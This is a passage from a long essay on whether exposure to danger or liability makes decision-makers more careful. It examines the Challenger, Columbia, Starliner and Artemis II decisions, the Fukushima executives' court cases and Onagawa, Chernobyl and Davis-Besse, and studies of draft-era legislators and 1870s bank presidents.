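Lund is the most likely to have changed his mind, since he had recommended delaying the launch before his colleagues asked him to think like a manager. Mulloy is harder to judge, because he had a detailed argument that the second ring would hold and defended it to the commission even after the accident. Stockton Rush was just as sure of *Titan*'s hull, and he dived in it himself.

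McDonald would not be on the shuttle either, but he wanted to delay the launch. His remark about a board of inquiry shows that he was thinking about having to defend the decision if it went wrong. The prospect of public blame may have had some of the effect on him that physical danger would have had. It did not have the same effect on Mulloy or Reinartz, who would face the same inquiry.

### Vaughan's account and its critics

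After years of studying these events, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had mostly followed the safety rules and had sincerely thought the risk acceptable. She had expected to find that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

On Vaughan's account, the mistake built up slowly. Engineers were surprised when they first found damage to an O-ring, because the design did not allow for any. They studied it, found reasons to think the joint would still seal, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. The next flight came back safely, and slightly worse damage on a later one seemed less alarming because they had already accepted some. She called this the normalisation of deviance. By January 1986 the people responsible for the boosters had years of written judgements that the joint was safe enough, and Boisjoly's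 evidence looked weak by comparison.

Much of the commission's evidence fits this account. Marshall formally restricted launches in July 1985 because of the O-rings, and Mulloy waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Mason recalled tests in which a ring still sealed after engineers had cut large pieces out of it. Feynman, who criticized the managers, described them reasoning in much this way. They claimed a safety factor of three because gas had eaten a third of the way into a ring, and a ring in a test had failed only when the cut was three times as deep. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. He wrote that a bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

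If Vaughan is right, making the managers share the danger would probably have made little difference, because they did not think there was much danger.

In a 1999 afterword to his book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that Vaughan had explained the launch decision by culture when the real explanation was power. The engineers and managers worked in the same culture and looked at the same charts, but the engineers wanted to stop the launch. The managers had the power to overrule them and used it. Boisjoly's testimony that he felt the managers were under heavy pressure to launch supports Perrow, as does the commission's finding about pleasing a customer.

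The two views are closer than they look. Vaughan explains well why managers had come to accept damaged O-rings by the start of 1986. She is less convincing about the evening before the launch, when Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation against launching without any new test results, after NASA, their customer, had complained. They may have sincerely believed in the new recommendation by the end of the evening, but they could have talked themselves into that belief because it suited them.

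### Astronauts in management, and the loss of *Columbia*

The Rogers Commission recommended that NASA move more astronauts into management, and that each flight's commander or a representative attend the flight readiness review and take part in accepting the vehicle for flight. People who had flown, or were about to, would then be present when managers discussed the dangers. Richard Truly, who had flown on the shuttle twice, became head of space flight within weeks of the accident and later led the agency.

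On 16 January 2003, insulating foam broke off the shuttle *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers wanted pictures from military satellites to assess the damage, but managers did not pursue them. The board that investigated the accident found that the engineers had been required to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, the same reversal of the burden of proof that Lund had described in 1986. William Readdy, then head of space flight and a veteran of three shuttle missions, accepted another agency's offer to take pictures only on condition that it did not interfere with other work, and nobody took any.

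A week into *Columbia*'s flight, NASA flight director Steve Stich emailed the commander and pilot about the foam. He wrote that experts had reviewed the film and that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". He told them mainly so that a reporter's question would not surprise them. He did not tell them that engineers had asked for pictures and had not received them. The shuttle broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven aboard.

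*Columbia*'s crew were better informed than *Challenger*'s in one way, but they were no better off because they heard the managers' conclusion without the engineers' doubts. The investigators thought that a rescue by the shuttle *Atlantis* would have been difficult but possible if NASA had found the damage early enough. If the crew had known about the dispute, they could at least have pressed for pictures of the damage.

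### The 2006 launch of STS-121

Three years later, NASA's managers again argued about foam, this time openly. Before shuttle mission STS-121, in the summer of 2006, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor recommended against launching until engineers had redesigned some foam-covered brackets on the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them.

Unlike the officials who approved the *Challenger* launch, Griffin had heard the objection before he decided, and newspapers had reported it. He argued that the launch mostly put the vehicle at risk, because if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could stay on the International Space Station until another one came for them. Scolese and O'Connor kept their objections on record but did not appeal, largely because they accepted this argument. The shuttle launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July.

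Former astronauts differed in how cautious they were in these years. O'Connor, who had flown twice, wanted to wait, whereas Readdy, who had flown three times, did not push for pictures of *Columbia*. Risking their lives in a shuttle does not seem to make people reliably cautious, and neither man was at risk on the flight he was judging.

### Starliner comes home empty

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts for the first time. As it approached the space station, five of its 28 small steering thrusters failed, and for a while it could not move forward. The crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, docked after controllers recovered four of the thrusters. They had expected to stay about eight days, but NASA and Boeing spent the summer trying to work out whether the thrusters would fail again on the way home.

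On 24 August NASA decided to bring Starliner back empty and leave the astronauts on the station until a SpaceX capsule could collect them the following year. According to SpaceNews, everyone who represented NASA in the review agreed, while Boeing was willing to fly the crew home. "They believe in their vehicle," said Ken Bowersox, NASA's head of space operations. Boeing also had the most money at stake. It had lost $1.6 billion on Starliner under a fixed-price contract, and a successful return with the crew would have helped its case. But the astronauts' deaths would have hurt Boeing far more than a safe return would have helped it, so its financial stake does not show that its confidence was false.

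The NASA managers chose the cautious option even though none of them would have been in the capsule. They had reasons that Thiokol's managers lacked, including another way to get the astronauts home. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA* (2024) adds that the two lost shuttles weighed heavily on the officials. Bowersox had been aboard the space station when *Columbia* broke up. Bill Nelson, NASA's administrator, had flown on the shuttle mission just before *Challenger*'s last. Stich, who had sent the reassuring email in 2003, now ran NASA's commercial crew programme. He explained the decision by saying that there was "just too much risk for the crew". He was on the ground both times, but his experience and what the engineers could tell him had changed.

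NASA polled several offices, including engineering, safety, medical and flight operations, but not the astronauts themselves. A NASA official said the astronauts had been briefed and supported the decision. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that they also pressed from the station for more data analysis, more testing and more involvement by senior leaders. But after they returned, a Fortune (2025) headline quoted one of them as saying of flying on the capsule again, "I'd get on in a heartbeat".

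Starliner landed safely in New Mexico on 7 September. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reports that NASA officials said a crew would have survived, but still thought they had made the right choice. But one thruster on the crew capsule failed during the return, and investigators later found that losing its only backup would have killed anyone aboard.

### The inquiry into Starliner

In February 2026 NASA published an investigation that made the 2024 decision look much less orderly. Stich had told reporters at the time that the meetings were tense but had not involved yelling and screaming. Investigators interviewed 66 people, and The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes one who said, "There was yelling in meetings," and another who called the environment probably the ugliest they had worked in. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026)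 cites witnesses who said managers berated safety engineers and ignored dissent.

Some of those interviewed felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Lund had said much the same 40 years earlier. One person compared arguing against the optimists to pushing a rock uphill. The cautious side won anyway, so in this case a bad process did not lead to a bad decision.

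The investigators were more critical of the decision to launch with a crew. Thrusters had failed on both earlier test flights, and tests before 2019 had suggested that they could get hotter than their makers had qualified them for. NASA accepted the risk without solving the problem, and the investigators said this mischaracterised its seriousness. They also traced part of the trouble to NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts. NASA acknowledged that this aim had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the flight. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the investigators described the leadership as "overly risk-tolerant" and mentioned schedule pressure and tired decision-makers.

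This complicates the question of consent. In 2024 a NASA official said of Wilmore and Williams that test pilots "know those risks going in". They knew that a first flight is dangerous, but Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator in late 2025, said that the agency had put the crew at risk in ways that people did not fully understand at the time. *Challenger*'s managers heard a warning and failed to pass it on, whereas NASA misjudged the danger of Starliner, so it could not have described that danger properly to the crew even if it had told them everything it believed.

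NASA has since become more careful about the Starliner capsule. Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency planned to fly the next one without a crew and wait until 2028 to put astronauts aboard. By late October the uncrewed flight was due in January 2027, according to Emily B's *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (2026).

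### Artemis II: a crew who heard the arguments

The four astronauts who flew around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026 knew far more about the main danger they faced than *Challenger*'s crew had known about theirs. An Orion capsule, the type they flew in, had returned from an uncrewed flight in 2022 with damage at more than 100 places on its heat shield, which protects it from temperatures of about 5,000°F (2,760°C) during re-entry. Engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the shield because the material was not porous enough to let it out.

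NASA had already fitted the same kind of shield to the next capsule, and replacing it would have meant a delay of at least 18 months. Managers decided to keep it and change the capsule's path through the atmosphere so that less gas would be trapped. Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident Artemis 2 heat shield will protect crew during re-entry* (2026) reports that the crew attended the meetings where experts reviewed the data. The commander, Reid Wiseman, said that anyone about to board who had heard the same discussions would feel just as comfortable. The pilot, Victor Glover, pointed out that the critics had not been in those meetings from the start, but thanked them for making NASA check its work more thoroughly.

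One of those critics was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher. He argued that NASA's computer model could predict when cracks would start but not how they would grow, and that their growth was what could destroy the shield. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, sat on the independent team that reviewed the problem. He agreed that the model could not predict crack growth but was impressed that it had reproduced the 2022 damage and matched laboratory tests. He had serious doubts about flying a crew until a three-hour meeting on 8 January 2026, where engineers took him through their analysis.

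Camarda was at the same meeting and came away unconvinced. *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, an account apparently by Camarda, complains that Isaacman opened the meeting by declaring the decision final. If he did, the meeting was a poor test of whether dissent could change anything, although Isaacman described it as a way to hear opposing opinions.

The crew's agreement is good evidence that they consented, but weaker evidence that the shield was safe. They had learned about the shield largely from the people who wanted to fly it, and they would have lost or long postponed a trip to the Moon if NASA had replaced it. Astronauts also volunteer for dangerous work, so they are likely to accept more risk than most people. The launch decision belonged to the mission managers, who were unanimous, according to Wattles.

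Orion splashed down safely off San Diego on 10 April. In its first inspections NASA found much less damage to the heat shield than in 2022, and the crew praised the shield at their first news conference, as AP's *Artemis II astronauts praise their moonship's performance, especially the heat shield* (2026) reports. The reduced damage supports the engineers' explanation, since they had predicted it. The safe landing alone is weaker evidence, because even if the chance of losing the crew had been as high as 1 in 20, they would still have come home 95% of the time. Camarda had expected them to return safely, but he worried that NASA would take a safe return as proof that it had made the decision well.

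## Nuclear accidents and court cases: plant staff, executives and neighbours

Astronauts choose to fly and nuclear plant staff choose their jobs, but an accident at a nuclear plant also endangers many thousands of neighbours, who may never have thought much about the reactors. The executives who decide how much to spend on protecting the plant usually work in a distant city. After the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, Japanese courts spent years deciding whether such executives should go to prison or pay damages out of their own money, so the accident is useful for studying legal as well as physical exposure.

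### The 15.7-metre estimate

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built four of Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors on ground 10 metres above the local reference sea level. Their emergency power equipment was on the ground floors or in the basements, with nothing to keep water out if a wave reached the buildings. In a 2002 long-term assessment, a government earthquake body concluded that an earthquake of a type that causes very large tsunamis could happen anywhere in the zone along the trench off north-eastern Japan, including off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. It estimated the chance over 30 years at about 20% for the whole zone and 6% for any particular stretch.

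Regulators asked TEPCO that August to calculate what such an earthquake would do to the plant. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes, according to the Tokyo High Court's judgment in a later shareholders' lawsuit, published by the Courts of Japan. The regulators eventually let the company treat such an earthquake as one possibility in a research project.

TEPCO returned to the question when regulators told all utilities to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines. Its civil engineers expected the experts reviewing the results to insist on the 2002 assessment, so they had a subsidiary calculate the wave height from it. The subsidiary reported in March 2008 that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site and flood the buildings of reactors 1 to 4.

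On 10 June the engineers briefed Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, on the estimate for more than an hour and a half. The figure startled everyone there. A wall alone would have to be 10 metres high, on ground 10 metres above sea level, to keep the water out. Muto asked for more work on several points, then decided on 31 July to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the assessment before TEPCO built anything. He told his superior, Ichiro Takekuro, in early August (Supreme Court of Japan, 2025).

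It is less clear what the two men at the top, Tsunehisa Katsumata and Masataka Shimizu, knew. Both attended a meeting in February 2008 where a handout gave an early estimate of tsunami height, 7.7 metres or more. CNIC's *News Watch*, the bulletin of a Japanese anti-nuclear group, reports that the company's executive committee had approved protective measures before the defendants delayed them. The High Court rejected this, finding that tsunamis were not on the committee's agenda. In early 2009 Masao Yoshida, who ran the department in charge of nuclear plant equipment, told a meeting that both men attended that some people thought a wave of about 14 metres was possible, and nobody asked him where the figure came from.

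This partly resembles *Challenger*, in that engineers knew of the danger and managers would not listen. But Boisjoly was afraid of losing the shuttle the next morning, while the TEPCO engineers testified that they wanted to use the 2002 assessment mainly because the plant would not pass its review otherwise. The High Court found that none of them thought a great wave was imminent. They had a motive to deny real fear, since admitting it would have meant explaining why they did not push harder. But the outside scholars TEPCO consulted in 2008 also accepted the delay, and one doubted that such an earthquake would happen off Fukushima at all.

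Other power companies heard about the plan to wait. At Japan Atomic Power, which ran the Tokai Daini plant further south, someone asked whether it was all right to put things off. The company went along with TEPCO's approach to the review, but that December it began building flood defences, including an embankment and flood doors, and finished them in nine months. The High Court considered the doors inadequate and doubted that the company had believed the assessment. Even so, TEPCO clearly had options between doing nothing and building an enormous wall.

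### Who was in danger in March 2011

The tsunami on 11 March killed two young TEPCO workers in a turbine-building basement. Hydrogen explosions over the next few days injured 13 people, according to the later criminal charges. The government raised the emergency dose limit for workers from 100 to 250 millisieverts so that they could keep working. By the usual rule of thumb, 250 millisieverts adds a little over one percentage point to a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer. On 15 March TEPCO sent about 650 people away from the site, and around 70 stayed. Six workers exceeded the new limit, and the highest dose was nearly 680 millisieverts.

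Yoshida was in charge of them. He had become the plant's manager in June 2010, two years after sitting in on Muto's briefing. The High Court lists him among those who had felt no urgency about the estimate, and nothing in its judgment suggests that nine months of working beside the sea had made him more worried. He stayed at the plant through the worst of the accident and died of cancer in 2013. TEPCO said radiation was unlikely to have caused the cancer.

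Katsumata was in Beijing when the earthquake struck, and Shimizu was in western Japan. About 154,000 people had to leave their homes, according to Fortune (2022), and Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that more than 22,600 were still living as evacuees in May 2026. The prosecution attributed 44 deaths to the evacuation, nearly all of them due to long journeys and waits. Sick and old people were in far more danger than their healthy adult neighbours.

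Local governments had agreed to host the plant, and their towns had gained jobs and subsidies from it. But the neighbours could not have weighed those benefits against the 15.7-metre estimate, because TEPCO did not give it even to the regulator until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

### The executives in court

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court (criminal) | Acquits Katsumata, Takekuro and Muto |
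| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court (civil) | Orders those three and Shimizu to pay TEPCO ¥13.321 trillion |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court (criminal) | Upholds the acquittals |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court (criminal) | Makes the acquittals of Takekuro and Muto final |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court (civil) | Cancels the whole award |

Public prosecutors had decided not to charge anyone. A panel of citizens voted twice to overrule them, and lawyers appointed by the court then brought the case. Katsumata died in October 2024, before the case ended.

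The civil case was a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf and any money goes to the company. The District Court awarded ¥1.615 trillion for decommissioning, ¥7.0834 trillion for compensation and ¥4.6226 trillion for decontamination, or about $97 billion in total. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports the court's view that TEPCO could have made the main buildings watertight in about two years, and that this could have prevented the accident.

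The High Court reversed this. It reasoned that if the directors could foresee a dangerous wave clearly enough to have a duty to act at once, they would have had to shut the plant down, because the wave might have come before builders finished their work. Fukushima Daiichi and its sister plant, Fukushima Daini, supplied about 23% of the electricity in TEPCO's area. Fuel for replacement power would have cost at least ten times as much per unit, and prices would have had to rise. To justify a shutdown, the directors would have needed evidence that could persuade people who cared mostly about the power supply. The court found the 2002 assessment too weak for this, because the body that wrote it had graded its confidence in the location and probability as C on a scale from A to D.

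This argument is weak because it leaves out precautions short of a shutdown. Suppose flood protection would have cost ¥50 billion (an invented figure). It would have been worth buying if it removed a 0.4% chance of a ¥13.3 trillion loss. In 2004, TEPCO's contractor had put the chance of a 10-metre wave at just under 1 in 100,000 a year, which is far too low to justify the expense. But a revised study, delivered weeks after the accident, put it at just under 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 0.3% over 30 years. If even a tenth of the earthquakes in the government's 6% estimate had produced a large enough wave, the chance would have been 0.6%. On such numbers, a director could reasonably have bought protection without believing that the plant should close.

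The High Court answered that before 2011 nobody would have relied on watertight buildings alone against five metres of water, and that TEPCO had no realistic prospect of finishing larger works in time. This is a decent reason not to hold Muto liable for the accident, but a weaker reason to think he chose well in 2008, when he did not know how much time he had.

Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the acquittals but added an opinion that TEPCO had a duty to pass the estimate to the government promptly, and had failed to do so for more than two years and ten months. The government could then have ordered protective works. Each reactor had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months and could not restart until it met the required standard, so all the reactors at risk might have been off when the tsunami came. Kusano acknowledged that nobody can be sure the government would have given the order.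 Still, reporting the estimate would have cost much less than building a seawall, and it would have involved a decision-maker that did not make money from selling electricity.

TerraDaily reports that the shareholders said they would appeal, but the Supreme Court does not seem to have ruled on their case as of early December 2026.

### What legal exposure could have done

The four retired executives could never have paid ¥13 trillion. This is an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem, because an award of a few billion yen would also have ruined them. When Katsumata died, most of his family renounced their inheritance, and one child accepted it on terms that limited liability for any debts to the value of the estate.

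The case is a poor test of whether the fear of being sued makes executives careful, because in 2008 Muto had little reason to think that a court would ever examine his meetings. Derivative suits are rare in Japan because plaintiffs have little power to make a company hand over evidence, according to USALI's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*. This one was possible because the disaster had made so many facts public. The next generation of directors may fear being sued more, since the High Court wrote that, after Fukushima, courts should ask for less specific evidence of foreseeability and hold directors to a heavier responsibility than before.

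TEPCO itself had unlimited liability for nuclear damage, even without fault, and it could not pay either. The state advanced the money for compensation. Government auditors estimate that recovering all of it will take until at least the 2050 financial year, and 15 years longer if TEPCO's share price stays where it is, according to 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026). Evacuees are still suing. In September 2026 an Osaka court ordered TEPCO to pay 103 of them about ¥90 million in total but found that the state was not liable, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026).

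### Onagawa's higher ground

The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, and a wave of about 13 metres reached it. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it 14.8 metres above sea level. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, so the water peaked less than a metre below the main site. Several hundred people from nearby villages took shelter inside the plant.

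Much of the credit usually goes to Yanosuke Hirai, a senior engineer and former vice-president of the company. When the plant was being planned in the late 1960s, colleagues thought that a height of about 12 metres would be enough, but Hirai insisted on 14.8. If the site had been at 12 metres, the wave would have come over it after the ground sank by a metre.

Hirai died in 1986, two years after the first reactor started and 25 years before the tsunami. If the plant had flooded during his lifetime, he would have been in less danger than any of its neighbours, so he was not protecting himself.

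Knowledge of past tsunamis explains much more. Hirai came from the region and knew about a great tsunami in 869. Destructive tsunamis had also hit the coast around Onagawa in 1896 and 1933, so everyone planning a power station there had tsunamis in mind. TEPCO's planners had no such history to go on at Fukushima. They designed for a wave of about 3 metres, the height of one that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. They also cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres, partly to make it easier to pump seawater.

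But Hirai's colleagues had the same local history and would have settled for 12 metres, so his stubbornness seems to have mattered as well. The story should be treated with some caution because it comes from former colleagues and admirers who told it after 2011, when the outcome was known. Ryu and Meshkati, in a 2014 article on Onagawa in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, credit a stronger safety culture across Tohoku Electric. That is harder to reconcile with the company's conduct in 2008, when it supported TEPCO's decision to wait.

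Luck also played a part. Fukushima Daini had the same owner and executives as Fukushima Daiichi, and headquarters had shown no better judgement about it. The tsunami knocked out most of Daini's cooling, but one outside power line survived, and the staff laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand to restart the pumps.

### Chernobyl: danger without knowledge

On the night of 26 April 1986, Anatoly Dyatlov, deputy chief engineer at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine, was directing a test of safety systems at reactor 4 from the reactor's control room, a short walk from the core. He had strong reason to be careful for his own safety, and had reportedly already received a large dose of radiation in an accident at a submarine yard.

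The test was supposed to run at 700 megawatts of heat or more. While the operators were lowering the power, it fell suddenly to about 30 megawatts. They pulled out most of the control rods but could raise it only to about 200. Dyatlov let the test go ahead. When the operators pressed the emergency button to drop the rods back in, the graphite sections at the ends of the rods briefly increased the reaction instead of slowing it, and the reactor exploded. The blast and acute radiation sickness killed about 30 people within months, including two of the operators in the control room. Dyatlov survived a radiation dose that is often fatal, went to prison and died in 1995.

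The operators' ignorance of a design flaw explains Chernobyl better than overconfidence, the easy explanation for *Titan*. The reactor's designers had known about the effect of the control rods since tests at another plant in 1983, but had not made sure that the operators understood it. INSAG-7, an international review published in 1992, put much more weight on the design than the first Soviet account had. The designers were far away, while the people in the control room thought they had a button that would stop the reactor. Fear could not make them avoid a danger they didn't know about, though Dyatlov bears some responsibility for breaking the test plan.

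### Davis-Besse: charges for engineers, a settlement for the company

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found a hole about the size of an American football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a lining about three-eighths of an inch thick was holding back the high-pressure water.

In 2001 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had asked plants like Davis-Besse to check for cracks in the reactor lid by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until a refuelling stop planned for the spring, because every day offline costs money. It told the NRC that earlier inspections had found nothing alarming, and the two sides settled on mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later criticised the agency for giving weight to the company's costs and for, in effect, demanding absolute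 proof of danger before it would close a plant. NASA's engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof.

Much of what FirstEnergy had told the NRC was false, because boric acid deposits had kept inspectors from seeing large parts of the lid. In 2006 the company admitted that employees had knowingly misled the regulator, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. No senior executive stood trial, but prosecutors charged the engineer Andrew Siemaszko, the engineering manager David Geisen and the contractor Rodney Cook. Juries acquitted Cook and convicted Siemaszko and Geisen, who received probation and small fines.

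It is unclear whether those convicted were the ones who knew. Siemaszko maintained that he had pressed for a proper cleaning of the lid and that his managers had refused. A panel of NRC administrative judges, hearing Geisen's case separately, found that the evidence did not prove he had known the statements were false.

Prosecutors charge the people who wrote or signed the false statements because those are the acts they can prove. An executive who sets the restart date and never asks about the lid leaves much less evidence. So people who could not have stopped the plant by themselves can face prosecution, and executives have a reason not to ask. The larger financial penalty was probably the two years Davis-Besse spent out of service, which cost FirstEnergy several hundred million dollars. Shareholders, who had not known about the hole either, bore that loss.

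### Owners who pay for each other's accidents

American law requires every reactor owner to help pay for a large accident at anyone else's reactor. Under the Price-Anderson Act, passed in 1957 and extended in 2024 until the end of 2065, each plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every owner in the country owes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a surcharge of up to 5%, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With some 95 reactors, about $16 billion is available. No owner has yet had to make these payments. Private insurance covered the claims after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

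A company with 20 reactors could owe more than $3 billion for an accident at another company's plant, so its board has reason to care how other companies run their reactors. The scheme does less to make a company careful with its own, because the owner of the failed reactor pays the same amount per reactor as everybody else. Owners have other reasons to be careful, mainly that an accident would cause them to lose the reactor. They aren't liable for damages above the cap, and Congress has to decide who pays the rest. The award in the TEPCO case was about six times as large as the American fund.

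Three Mile Island also led the industry to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced nuclear staff to inspect each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plants from 1 to 5 and reveals the grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how embarrassing a poor grade is in front of the other chief executives. The industry's mutual insurer also takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

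INPO can also bypass a chief executive and complain to the board. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on shift. INPO, which had been warning the owner for years, then had its president send the board a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the chief executive soon left. Such reputational exposure reaches people whom a lawsuit might miss, and it can come before an accident. But it depends on what the inspectors find. INPO's teams visited Davis-Besse while the acid was eating into the lid and missed the damage. INPO also keeps its grades confidential, so the neighbours of a badly run plant cannot use them to complain.

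### Ownership and safety across the American fleet

These accounts each cover a single plant, but Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) covers nearly all US reactors. Starting in the late 1990s, about half of them moved from regulated utilities, which could usually recover their costs from customers, to companies that sold power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would skimp on safety. Hausman used records of unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious rule violations and workers' radiation doses to compare the change in safety at these reactors with the change over the same years at reactors that stayed regulated.

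Safety did not get worse after the sales, and on some measures it improved, even though the reactors were producing more electricity. This is probably because an owner that sells electricity at market prices earns nothing while a reactor is off, and the faults that cause unplanned shutdowns are often safety faults too. The new owners had a larger share of both the gains from running well and the losses from small failures.

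The incentive to keep a reactor running can also work against safety, as it did at Davis-Besse, because it rewards avoiding inspections as well as preventing breakdowns. Hausman could measure common, fairly minor problems, but the data included no meltdowns. The new owners may have become better at preventing shutdowns without becoming any better at preventing a disaster that might happen once in thousands of years of operation.

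### How much a few cases can prove

People write about Fukushima because it melted down and about Onagawa because it did not. They rarely write about the executive who put off a sea wall at a plant that no wave ever reached, or the engineer who insisted on an expensive wall that turned out not to be needed. To find out whether unexposed executives make worse decisions, we would have to count these people as well. We would also have to count the exposed decision-makers whose choices never drew attention. Even if sharing the danger halved the number of reckless choices, some people like Dyatlov and Rush would still make them, and histories would still focus on those cases.

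Single cases are better for refuting general claims than for measuring how often, or how much, exposure makes a difference. Dyatlov's case refutes the claim that people in danger are always careful, and Hirai's refutes the claim that only people in danger are careful. The cases also don't separate the effect of exposure from the effects of other differences between people. Muto differed from the staff at Fukushima Daiichi in where he worked, but also in his rank, training, information and responsibility for the company's costs. Yoshida's case comes closest to a fair comparison, since he had the same estimate at headquarters and later at the plant, but he is one man, and the tsunami came only nine months after he moved to the plant.

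## Statistical and laboratory tests: do people choose differently when they are exposed?

To test whether exposure changes decisions, economists have compared decision-makers who do the same job but are more or less exposed because of accidents of birth, marriage or law. The ideal test would put a randomly chosen half of a group of senators or chief executives in danger and compare their decisions with those of the other half, but nobody can run that experiment.

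### Legislators with sons of draft age

The US Congress voted repeatedly on conscription between 1917 and 1974. Some members had sons of draft age, while others had daughters of the same age, who could not be drafted. A child's sex is a matter of chance, so the two groups should have voted alike unless the danger to their own sons influenced members' votes.

McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023), in *No Kin in the Game*, collected 140 votes on conscription and the family details of 2,287 senators and representatives. Members with a draft-age son voted for conscription 56% of the time, compared with 63% for members who had only daughters of that age. After adjusting for family size and other differences, the gap was 7 to 11 percentage points. Belonging to the president's party made about as much difference. Having a draft-age son made no difference on votes unrelated to the draft.

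McGuirk and colleagues also compared members whose only son was just under the upper age limit with those whose only son had just passed it. Members whose son had passed the limit were about 19 percentage points more likely to vote for conscription. The study found no such jump when a daughter passed the same age.

Finally, they followed the same members over time. Support for conscription rose by about 12.5 points in the year after a member's youngest son became too old for it. The estimate for any single year is rough, but support stayed higher for several years. Much of the members' opposition went away once their own sons were safe. This bears on Taleb and Sandis's argument that exposure gives people a reason to investigate a risk. If having a son in danger had taught members what conscription did to other families, they should have gone on opposing it.

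The danger was fairly small, since a man who registered for the draft in these wars had about a 0.2% chance of dying in battle. Members could also expect to spend money or political favours on keeping a son out of the fighting. But a single vote rarely decides anything, even in the Senate, so a member who voted for conscription hardly increased his son's risk. A purely calculating parent would have voted with the party while hoping to lose the vote. Dread or family pressure probably explains part of the effect, which suggests that exposure can influence people even when their own decision makes little difference to the outcome.

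The main threat to the study is how it sorted votes as for or against conscription. It was often unclear which side of an amendment favoured conscription, and the study left out 92 votes for that reason. Sorting votes by how well-known hawks and doves had voted, which made some of those 92 usable, gave much the same result. The study probably underestimates the effect, because some of the daughters had husbands of draft age.

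Here the physical risk fell on members' children rather than on the members themselves, and it made members more cautious about conscription. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that if every member had been exposed in this way, 30 of the 88 votes that conscription's supporters won would have gone the other way, including Senate votes on ending the draft in 1970 and leaving south-east Asia in 1971. But more caution does not necessarily mean better decisions. In August 1941, less than four months before Pearl Harbor, the House extended draftees' service by a single vote. If one more member had had a child at risk, the army's new soldiers might have been sent home.

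### Bankers whose wives' money was safe

In the 1870s, the president of a New England bank could lose more than he had invested in it. Shareholders of national banks had "double liability", so if the bank failed, the regulator could take a further sum from them, up to the original value of their shares. Presidents often owned a large part of the bank, 20% on average among the hundred or so whose holdings are on record. Under the old common law, a husband owned most of what his wife brought to the marriage, so his creditors could take that too.

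Between the 1840s and 1862, the New England states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married afterward. Two bank presidents in the same town could therefore run similar banks under the same rules but have very different amounts at stake, depending on when they had married.

Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used this difference to test whether bankers with less to lose took more risk. They traced 546 of the 687 men who ran these banks between 1867 and 1873 through marriage and census records. The average bank had $1.34 of loans and securities for every dollar of capital. At banks whose presidents had married after a law passed, the figure was about 10 cents higher. These presidents were also slower to write off bad loans and made more loans that broke the banking rules.

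A financial panic in 1873 began a depression that lasted until 1878. By 1877, according to Koudijs and colleagues, banks with protected presidents had lost an extra 5% of their capital, and their deposits had fallen by 13% more than those of other banks. The differences were largest where the president's wife came from a rich family, as one would expect if they depended on how much money the law protected.

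Elijah Drew of Boston shows how this could happen. His second wife, whom he married in 1855 after the law had changed, was heir to an estate of $250,000. He started the Eleventh Ward Bank in 1872, rolled bad loans over into new ones, and ignored an examiner's advice not to pay dividends. The bank collapsed in 1877. Regulators claimed $140,000 from Drew and recovered nothing. His wife had promised to support the bank to save his good name, but changed her mind when she learned how much it had lost. Other protected presidents did well. Edwin McNeil of Litchfield, Connecticut, broke the rules by lending mostly to one local railway, which survived the depression.

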